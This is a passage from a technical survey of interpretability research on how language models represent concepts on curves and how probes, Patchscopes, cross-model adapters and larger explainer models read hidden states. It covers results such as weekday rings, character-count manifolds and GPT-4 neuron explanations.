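However, the models need not calculate by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is month 8, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18 of 32 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the months question into an addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum, 14, or sometimes 114. The model also represents the sum on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. It can still use the circle at the word "August" to identify the starting month, which is consistent with the earlier intervention.

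### Between the days

Distance along a fitted curve can predict a model's behaviour better than straight-line distance. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-28 hidden states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for people's ages. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, it fell to 0.89, 0.53 and 0.36. Steering along the curve moved probability from one day to the next in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days.

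This suggests a continuous ring, and Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state slightly towards Sunday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a smooth change there almost automatically produces a smooth change in the answer. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2 instead, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

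They also tested what the gaps between days might represent. Clock times shifted the state by at most 6.3° around the ring, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Steering the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty did not fill the gaps either, because prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the state towards the centre instead of around the ring.

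The weekday arcs therefore seem to come from the researchers' curve-fitting, although the order of the days is real. Separate states are especially likely for a concept with only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### Character counts and numerical estimates

Character counts offer better evidence that a model uses a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Yet the average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

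In one prompt, the line held 42 characters and the limit was about 50, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the average state for 42 with the average for another count, in the six dimensions alone, changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions greatly worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break.

These interventions show that the model uses the subspace. One attention head's weights rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full, which makes the head attend to the previous line break. This peak depends on the curve, because if both numbers lay on straight lines, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and their product would keep rising. A curve also keeps 150 counts distinguishable without very long vectors.

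*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) looks for curves in how a model represents the estimates it forms from its prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions roughly matched the distribution's mean and spread. They call this implicit estimate a belief. The hidden states traced one curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and another as the spread varied.

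A linear probe with about 18,000 weights identified which of nine means was used to generate a list, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. The probe's weights changed gradually from one mean to the next, and a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further away, which indicates that the activations follow a curve as the mean changes.

Sarfati and colleagues then steered states from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering in a straight line made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, so Gupta and colleagues' concern about late layers applies here too. The evidence is also limited to lists of numbers.

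### Sparse autoencoders on curves

In principle, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a curve with a few directions that span its subspace. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this "capture" and contrast it with "shattering", in which each direction covers a separate stretch of the curve, and "dilution", in which many redundant directions overlap. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. The SAEs preserved the curves in their reconstructions but needed far more directions than the curves had dimensions. On the curve for years, some directions responded to a decade and others to years ending in the same digit.

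This is a problem for anyone who interprets one direction at a time. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives an example from a curve of words that rhyme, more or less, with "-ore". Automatic labels for the SAE directions on it include words beginning with "Hor", the prefix "Port" and the word "Corporate", but none mentions rhyme. (Goodfire is an interpretability company whose researchers led much of the 2026 work on curves.)

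The directions can be regrouped afterwards, but not reliably. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping directions that point in similar ways, but in Bhalla and colleagues' test on colours, days and temperatures, this method failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping directions using statistics on which ones activate together worked better. This also revealed a previously unlabelled curve representing the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

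### Several linear probes together

Linear methods can still work on curves, because a curve often lies in a small linear subspace, as the character counts do. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. Their circular probe consists of two linear regressions, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

Comparing the weights of separate linear probes can also reveal a curve. In the seven-day example, the natural weight vector for each day points from the centre to that day. The seven vectors therefore form the same ring, and the angles between them show the order of the days, which the probes' accuracies did not. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 150 character counts, and six dimensions captured 82% of the variation in the probes' weights.

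### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned this idea into a method for fitting the curve itself. The Manifold Probe assumes that a hidden state x is the sum of a part φ(z), which depends only on the value z of some concept, such as a year, and a part that depends on everything else. It describes the curve φ as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

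where each f is a function of the year and each u is a direction in activation space. An ordinary linear probe for years tries to predict z itself. The Manifold Probe also learns which functions of z a linear probe can predict:

1. It chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b together, to minimise Σ(f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f∫f″(z)² dz. The first penalty discourages large weights and the second discourages wiggly functions. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution.
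2. It repeats this for further functions, each uncorrelated with those already found.
3. For each function, it uses linear regression to find u, the direction in which the hidden states move as f(z) increases. Adding up the terms gives the curve.

Once the penalties are fixed, the method finds the functions by solving an eigenvalue problem exactly, so the fit doesn't depend on a random starting point. On the seven-day circle, it would find the cosine and sine of the angle and then stop, because every linear readout in that plane is a combination of those two functions and a constant.

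Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B's hidden states for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half of them for testing. The most predictable function was almost the year itself, and it did about as well as ordinary linear regression on the year. Other functions were also linearly readable. Five functions at layer 16, rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades, with test R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. For places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude.

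Modell tested whether the model uses the curve for time by adding 100φ(z) to the hidden state at the end of a title, for each target year z, and asking for the release date. This made years near the target more likely, most strongly around layers 8 and 14, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Modell compared this only with unsteered runs, so the test doesn't show that the curve steers better than a straight line would.

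The three-dimensional curve used for steering has only about 25,000 fitted numbers, compared with the subject's 7 billion parameters. Researchers therefore do not need a large reader to recover a curve when they know which concept to look for and can label enough examples. For the largest models, Modell estimates that this could take tens of thousands of examples, or fewer if PCA first reduces the number of dimensions.

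## Patching a 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states into a 13-billion-parameter one

The Manifold Probe needs a known concept and thousands of labelled examples. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels. It inserts a hidden state into a language model that is processing a question, and lets the model answer. The paper also proposes using a more capable model to explain a smaller one, and tries this with a 13-billion-parameter reader and a 7-billion-parameter subject. In most of its experiments, though, the same model is both subject and reader.

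### How a Patchscope works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden state for "United States" gives access to the country's largest city.

1. Run the subject on a text that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state h at the word "States" at some layer ℓ.
2. Apply a map f to h. If the subject and the reader are the same model, f can leave h unchanged. Otherwise it converts h into a vector the reader can accept.
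3. Run the reader on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x", up to some layer ℓ*.
4. Replace the reader's hidden state for "x" at that layer with f(h).
5. Let the reader compute its remaining layers and generate text, and check whether "New York City" appears in it.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the subject the "source model" and the reader the "target model". The second term is easy to misread because many other papers use it for the subject.

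The second prompt does not mention the United States, so the reader gets no more information from the original text. But the reader can still add information from its own training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that h might identify only the country and the reader's layers after ℓ* might then supply the largest city.

The second prompt can also ask for an open-ended description. One such prompt lists examples like "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with "x". With this prompt, Vicuna 13B read its own hidden states for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". From layers 1 and 2, it described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 5, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6, it named Diana and gave the years of her birth and death. The hidden state at "Wales" therefore seems to take in the earlier words of the name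 over several layers. The dates need not have been in the hidden state, since the reader could supply them from memory once it had the name.

Failures can also be misleading. If the researcher inserts the vector at a later layer, the reader's earlier layers have already processed the letter "x", which can affect the words the reader generates. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B produced descriptions such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept" from layer 7 onwards.

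### A comparison with linear probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the method with probes, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, as both subject and reader. They used 12 tasks with 1,453 data points in total, and took the hidden states from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned each entity. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to choose among the answers in its training data. The table gives selected results, averaged over the layers that supplied the hidden states.

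| Task | Probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Food's phase (solid, liquid or gas) or other substance's | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Object's broader category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one, the object's broader category. The other five showed no significant difference. The Patchscope's advantage was most consistent in the early layers, and almost all the cases where it did worse came from later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the later hidden states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes other facts harder to extract.

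The probes had very little training data, with fewer than 40 data points on six of the tasks. A probe also cannot predict an answer that is missing from its training data, which matters most for tasks like naming CEOs, where almost every company has a different answer. The probes scored zero on seven further tasks, including capital cities, and the main comparison excludes these.

The scoring also favoured the Patchscope. Its answer counted as correct if the right words appeared within 20 generated tokens for any insertion layer ℓ*, while the probe made only one prediction. The extra attempts help most when there are few possible answers, as with a substance's phase. The shortage of training examples also hurts the probe least in those cases. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J could produce when prompted in plain text, so the model doing the reading could already produce every answer.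 The significance tests are lenient because they treat layers as independent samples, although neighbouring layers give similar results.

The comparison is therefore good evidence for using Patchscopes when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that they extract more information from a hidden state than a well-trained probe would.

### The larger reader

Vicuna 7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries and Vicuna 13B's have 5,120, so the vector needs converting. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant:

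f(h) = Ah + b

The matrix A has 5,120 × 4,096 = 20,971,520 weights and b has 5,120 entries, for a total of 20,976,640 parameters, or about 0.3% of the subject model's parameter count. The map is equivalent to 5,120 linear regressions, each predicting one entry of the reader's hidden state from the subject's entire hidden state.

Fitting the map for a pair of layers involved running both models on the same 10,000 text excerpts and minimising the squared distance between f(h) and the larger model's hidden state. The regression for each output coordinate thus had 10,000 examples for its 4,097 unknowns. The excerpts were ordinary unlabelled text, so the map could not learn the answers to a particular task, as a powerful probe can.

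In the first test, the reader had to recover the subject's next-token prediction from an intermediate hidden state. With the best combinations of layers, the reader's top choice matched the subject's up to about 70% of the time for Vicuna and about 80% for Pythia, where the subject had 6.9 billion parameters and the reader had 12 billion. Inserting the hidden state into an early layer of the reader worked best.

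The second test used the description prompt on 200 well-known and 200 obscure entities, and scored each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's. For both groups, Vicuna 13B generally described the 7B model's hidden states better than the 7B model did. In Pythia, the 6.9B model described its own hidden states better than the 12B model described its own, and patching from the smaller model into the larger was less effective than in Vicuna. A larger model from the same family therefore does not always give better descriptions.

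The Vicuna result also has two possible explanations. The 13B model may extract more from the 7B model's hidden state, or it may recall more facts about the entity once it has the name. Either would increase the overlap with Wikipedia. When a model interprets its own hidden states, its later layers may add facts, but these at least come from the model being studied. A larger model can add facts that the smaller one never learned, so its answers need separate controls, such as checking what it would answer without the hidden state.

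### Why one network's vectors can make sense to another

Two models' hidden states can have the same width without being interchangeable. *NinaXander* (2026) notes that training gives each model its own coordinate system, so a vector passed across without conversion isn't in the coordinates the receiving layers use. But two models can have the same arrangement of points in different coordinates.

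Suppose the subject stores "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" at (0, −1), while the reader stores them at (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The reader's arrangement is the subject's turned by 90°, so the distances between words are the same even though the vectors differ. The pairs for "cat" and "dog" are enough to determine the linear map, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). This map also puts "car" in the right place, although that pair wasn't used to fit it. If the reader had stored "car" anywhere else, the map would have got it wrong. An adapter fitted on some texts works on others only to the extent that the two models share such an arrangement, although an affine adapter can also account for stretches and shifts.

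Model stitching tests this on real networks by running the first layers of one model, converting the hidden states with a learned map, and finishing the computation in the other model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched three pairs of models with affine maps in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The table shows the error in predicting the next token.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
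|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The fourth column gives the results for a larger reader. GPT-2 medium did about as well with GPT-2 small's hidden states as the small model did alone. In the other two pairs, the combination did worse than the smaller model alone, so the larger model could not use everything it received. Converting the smaller model's hidden states into the larger one's space and back raised the smaller model's error by less than 1% in all three pairs, so the map itself had not destroyed the information.

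*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on the same statistical model of reality, and that larger scale drives the convergence. If so, different models should arrange their hidden states in similar ways, and adapters between them should become easier to fit as the models grow.

Part of the evidence that networks converge on similar representations came from flawed measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common similarity scores rise with a model's width even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Deeper models also get higher scores when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs corresponded and recomputed the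 scores to estimate what chance alone would produce. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks still tended to place the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours but is much weaker when the test requires distances to match. Both studies compare different kinds of data, such as images and text, which is a harder case than two sizes of Vicuna. Still, their results are a reason to test each adapter rather than assume a good one exists.

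### Alignment without matched examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests shared geometry more strictly, by aligning two spaces without using the same text in both. Its method, vec2vec, works on text embeddings, each a single vector that an encoder network produces for a whole passage. Most of the encoders had between 109 and 278 million parameters, so the results don't show whether a larger reader helps.

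Vec2vec maps vectors from either encoder through an adapter into a shared space, then through another adapter into either encoder's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network classifies as real. Other loss terms penalize differences between a vector and its round-trip translation, and changes in the similarities between passages.

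Jha and colleagues then looked for each translated vector's nearest neighbour among 8,192 real ones. For encoders built on different base models, the nearest was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) of 0.74 to 0.87. The scores were just as high for encoders that all derived from BERT, but for those the nearest neighbour was correct at least 99% of the time even without translation, so they are weak evidence that the translation works.

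On medical records, which were unlike anything in the training data, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60%, depending on the base model. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. With only 10,000 vectors from one encoder, accuracy reached 1%.

The much simpler *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) groups the vectors in each space into clusters and pairs clusters across the two spaces by comparing the similarities among clusters within each space. It then fits a rotation to the pairs and refines it. This matched or beat vec2vec with 60,000 samples instead of 2 million, which suggests that the encoders' spaces differ mostly by a rotation. People who read hidden states seldom need either method, because they can run the subject and reader models on the same texts and collect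 as many matched pairs as they want.

### Later work with models of different sizes

Some follow-ups to Patchscopes, such as *Superscopes* (2025), use only one model. Work across model sizes has had mixed results. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped hidden states from Pythia 160M into Pythia 410M with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. Replacing the larger model's own hidden states with the mapped ones reduced its accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own states by the same procedure left its accuracy unchanged, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

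A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error of about 23% of the vector's length. The test was also hard, because the larger model could answer only 9% of the questions to begin with, and replacing states throughout a prompt disturbs a model more than replacing a single vector, as a Patchscope does. Even so, a good fit between hidden states does not guarantee that the reader model can use them.

Better maps between models may improve patching. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained maps for 42 pairings of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their method learns a weighted mixture of layers for each input, rather than matching each layer with one layer of the other model. For maps from a smaller model to a larger one, it scored 0.81 on a nearest-neighbour test, compared with 0.69 when they paired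 layers by relative depth. This suggests that the single-layer maps in Patchscopes leave out useful information.

Non-linear maps have brought a smaller gain, at least when the smaller model reads the larger one's states. *BridgeKV* (2026) converts the keys and values stored by Llama 3.1 8B's attention modules into a form Llama 3.2 1B can use. On questions about stories, a linear map scored 64.4 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, and adding a small non-linear correction raised the score to 67.0.

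Single directions can transfer across much larger gaps in model size. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used affine maps to transfer a steering vector from Qwen3 1.7B to models of up to 235 billion parameters. The vector makes a model check its reasoning less often. With its strength tuned for each model, it shortened answers to mathematics problems by 30% to 35%, but accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) points out that such a transfer tests only what one direction does in the new model, and that the two models' representations may still differ in other ways.

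All of these methods leave the reader's weights unchanged. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains the reader along with its adapter, which improves the answers considerably. When Llama 3.1 8B read its own hidden states through an untrained Patchscope, its answers scored 0.07 for word overlap, while a trained Qwen reader scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.30 with 14 billion.

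## Larger models as explainers: GPT-4 on GPT-2, and Llama 70B on Llama 8B

A large model can also explain a smaller one without receiving any of its vectors. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the texts that most activated individual neurons in GPT-2 and asked it what each neuron responded to. More recent work returns to passing vectors, but trains the explaining model to describe them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to describe directions inside the same 8-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than a copy of the model being explained, though its size may not be the reason.

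### How GPT-4 explained neurons

A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that a multi-layer perceptron computes partway through its work, before it adds its result to the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every one of them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

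1. Explain. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and chose the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts with the neuron's activation next to each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. Simulate. Another instance of GPT-4 received only the explanation and some test texts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

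Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "On Friday or in May" are (0, 8, 0, 0, 6). The simulator might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 0) from the explanation "days of the week", which gives a correlation of 0.75 with the real values. It might predict (0, 10, 0, 0, 10) from "days and months", which raises the correlation to 0.98.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL ran, and measured how far its output probabilities moved:

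ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D(simulated) is the average change in the output probabilities, and D(average) is the change when the neuron is instead fixed at its average value. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Because this score takes a lot of compute, they mostly relied on the correlation.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were probably low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which no short explanation can cover. The researchers therefore also searched for directions that were easier to explain, by alternately explaining a direction and adjusting it to better fit the simulated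 activations. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons.

Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores rose slowly as the explainer model grew but fell sharply as the subject model grew. Even GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, gave worse explanations than people did.

GPT-4 received one number per token, written as text, rather than a vector, so it wasn't a reader in the sense of the earlier sections. This means any capable language model can do the job without an adapter, however different its internal coordinates are from the subject's. But a single number per token leaves out almost all of the geometry, including how far apart two hidden states are. The result also describes one neuron's behaviour over many texts, whereas a Patchscope describes what one hidden state contains.

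### High scores for inaccurate explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They put words and phrases that fitted each explanation into sentences and recorded whether the neuron activated. They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

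Huang and colleagues show how a partly wrong explanation can still get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the random five does, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

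Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had any causal role. In a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's value with the one it had for a different input and checked whether the answer changed to match that input. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. GPT-4 may not be the cause, since a network can spread a concept over many neurons. Huang and colleagues also question whether single neurons are the right thing to explain.

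Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find, but language models still write the labels. Another successor, MAIA, lets a vision-capable version of GPT-4 run its own experiments on a neuron in an image model. GPT-4 can generate or edit images, measure the neuron's response, and revise its explanation. Atkinson and Feucht note that this gives the explainer causal evidence that a fixed list of texts doesn't provide.

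Predicting what a model will do is a more demanding use of the labels. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, whose size Anthropic has not published, to predict the behaviour of Gemma 3 27B. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b. Opus read the original conversation and estimated whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Over 1,294 cases, it reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the text alone and 0.812 when it could also look up the labels of the most active SAE directions. The labels therefore did not help Opus on this task, although they might help with behaviour whose cause is harder to guess from the text.

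### Training a reader to describe directions

Li and colleagues used labels of this kind as training data. They were testing what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model explains its own internals more accurately than another model can when both are trained to do so. Each training example paired an SAE direction v from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model being explained, with a label from Neuronpedia, a public database. The full training set had roughly 130,000 directions per layer.

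The reader receives a question such as "What does [v] mean at layer 12?", in which v takes the place of a word's vector at the reader's input. Training adjusts the reader to make the reference description E more probable, by minimising

L = −log p(E | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

averaged over directions v and layers ℓ. If the description is "names of cities" and the reader gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of the whole description is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3.

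Π_ℓ is the adapter, here a separate linear projection for each of the subject's layers. A reader that is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B doesn't need one. For Llama 3.1 70B, each projection has 8,192 × 4,096 weights, about 34 million per layer and a billion in total. Li and colleagues tried starting the projections from random weights. They also tried first running both models on ordinary web text and fitting the projections to bring the subject's hidden states close to the reader's, much as in Patchscopes.

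They trained five models as readers. Three were the same size as the subject and closely related to it: Llama 3.1 8B itself, the earlier Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been further trained as an assistant. The other two were Qwen3 8B, from a different company, and Llama 3.1 70B. The subject stayed frozen while the readers trained, so even the reader that started as a copy of it ended up slightly different.

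There were three sets of test vectors:

- SAE directions held out of training, 50 per layer for a total of 1,550.
- Full hidden states from web text. These are harder, because a hidden state combines many directions and the readers had trained only on single ones.
- Differences between the hidden states for two similar prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

For the held-out directions, GPT-4.1 mini judged how closely each description matched the reference label. For all three sets, Li and colleagues also used a simulator score similar to that of Bills and colleagues. A fine-tuned simulator uses the description to predict how strongly each token's hidden state aligns with v, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. A good description of a full hidden state lets the simulator predict which other hidden states point in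 a similar direction.

| Reader | Held-out directions (judge) | Held-out directions (simulator) | Full hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
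| Llama 3.1 70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

All scores are out of 100. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes each weight matrix and learns only a low-rank correction to it. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training direction with the largest dot product with v and returns that direction's label, without using a reader. The untrained model received each vector at five strengths, and its score counts only the best of the five descriptions.

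On held-out directions, the 70B model with a pre-trained projection scored about two points below the copy of the subject model when graded by the judge, and level with it when graded by the simulator. On full hidden states, it scored far below the copy, and also below the nearest-neighbour lookup and the untrained 8B model. The 70B model had learned to describe SAE directions, but much of that skill did not transfer to the subject's hidden states.

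The reference labels limit what the first two columns can show. The labels scored only 43.3 with the simulator, lower than several of the readers. Li and colleagues also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed only about 28% to plain mistakes by the reader and about 44% to bad labels. In one case, the label was about computational terms, but the reader correctly described the direction as responding to phrases like "rather than".

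### Identity, alignment and size

Li and colleagues' results support a looser version of their conclusion that models explain themselves better than other models do. Llama 3 8B scored practically the same as the subject's copy, despite having different weights from the subject. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, the closely related Gemma 2 9B Instruct explained it better than its own copy did, scoring 57.1 with the judge against the copy's 43.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5.

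The good readers all use a coordinate system close to the subject's. On the same text, Llama 3 8B's hidden states had a dot-product similarity of 97% with the subject's, compared with 85% for the Instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen3 8B. Qwen's low figure may only reflect different coordinates, but it still has to learn a conversion before it can use the vectors, whereas a copy of the subject can use them from the start.

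The two versions of the 70B reader are the best evidence for this explanation, since they differ only in the projection's starting point. Pre-training the projection closed about 84% of the gap to the LoRA-trained copy on held-out directions, as the judge scored them, 56% on full hidden states, and 39% on differences. The reader was the same model in both runs, so better alignment must account for these gains.

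The training method may account for part of the remaining gap. LoRA alone probably isn't the cause, because it worked as well as full training on the 8B copy. But that copy had no projection to learn, whereas in the 70B runs Li and colleagues trained the projections through low-rank updates too. Such updates can change a matrix in only a limited number of directions, so the random projection must have stayed largely random. According to their description, they also started Qwen3 8B with a random projection but trained it in full, and it scored 21.1 on full hidden states, compared with the 70B model's 12.6.

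Even the pre-trained projection may have been poor. The formula for fitting it, read literally, pairs layers with the same number, although the subject has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. Layer 31, almost at the end of the subject, would therefore be paired with a layer less than halfway through the reader. After fitting, the similarity between the two models' hidden states was still only 21%. The input-dependent layer mixtures of Sudakov and colleagues, which beat fixed pairings in their tests, might have given the large reader a better starting point.

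Alignment would also explain why the subject's copy needed so little data. With 1,024 training directions per layer, 0.8% of the total, it had reached 71% of its final judge score and 89% of its final score on full hidden states. At that point, Qwen3 8B had reached 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower. A reader that must learn both a coordinate conversion and how to write descriptions will need more labels, but it can learn the conversion from unlabelled text. Li and colleagues didn't test Qwen with a pre-trained projection, or the 70B model with less data, so the curves don't show how many labels a well-aligned large reader would need.

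### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Two further experiments used only equal-sized models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so they test privileged access but not the effect of reader size. Each model learned to explain both itself and the other, which controls for one model being the better explainer overall.

In the patching task, the subject completes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a short list of answers. The researchers then replace some of its hidden states with those from a prompt about Rome. The reader receives the original prompt, the position and layers of the change, and the average of the inserted vectors. It must predict whether the answer changes, and to what.

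In the hint task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". The reader receives the question and the hint, but no hidden states, and predicts what the subject would answer without the hint.

| Subject | Reader | Patching (%) | Patching without the vector (%) | Removing the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 83.4 |
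| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | – | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7 | – | 56.7 |

These are the percentages of predictions that were exactly right. On both tasks, each subject's own copy predicted more accurately than the other model. Without training, neither model got more than 9% right about itself.

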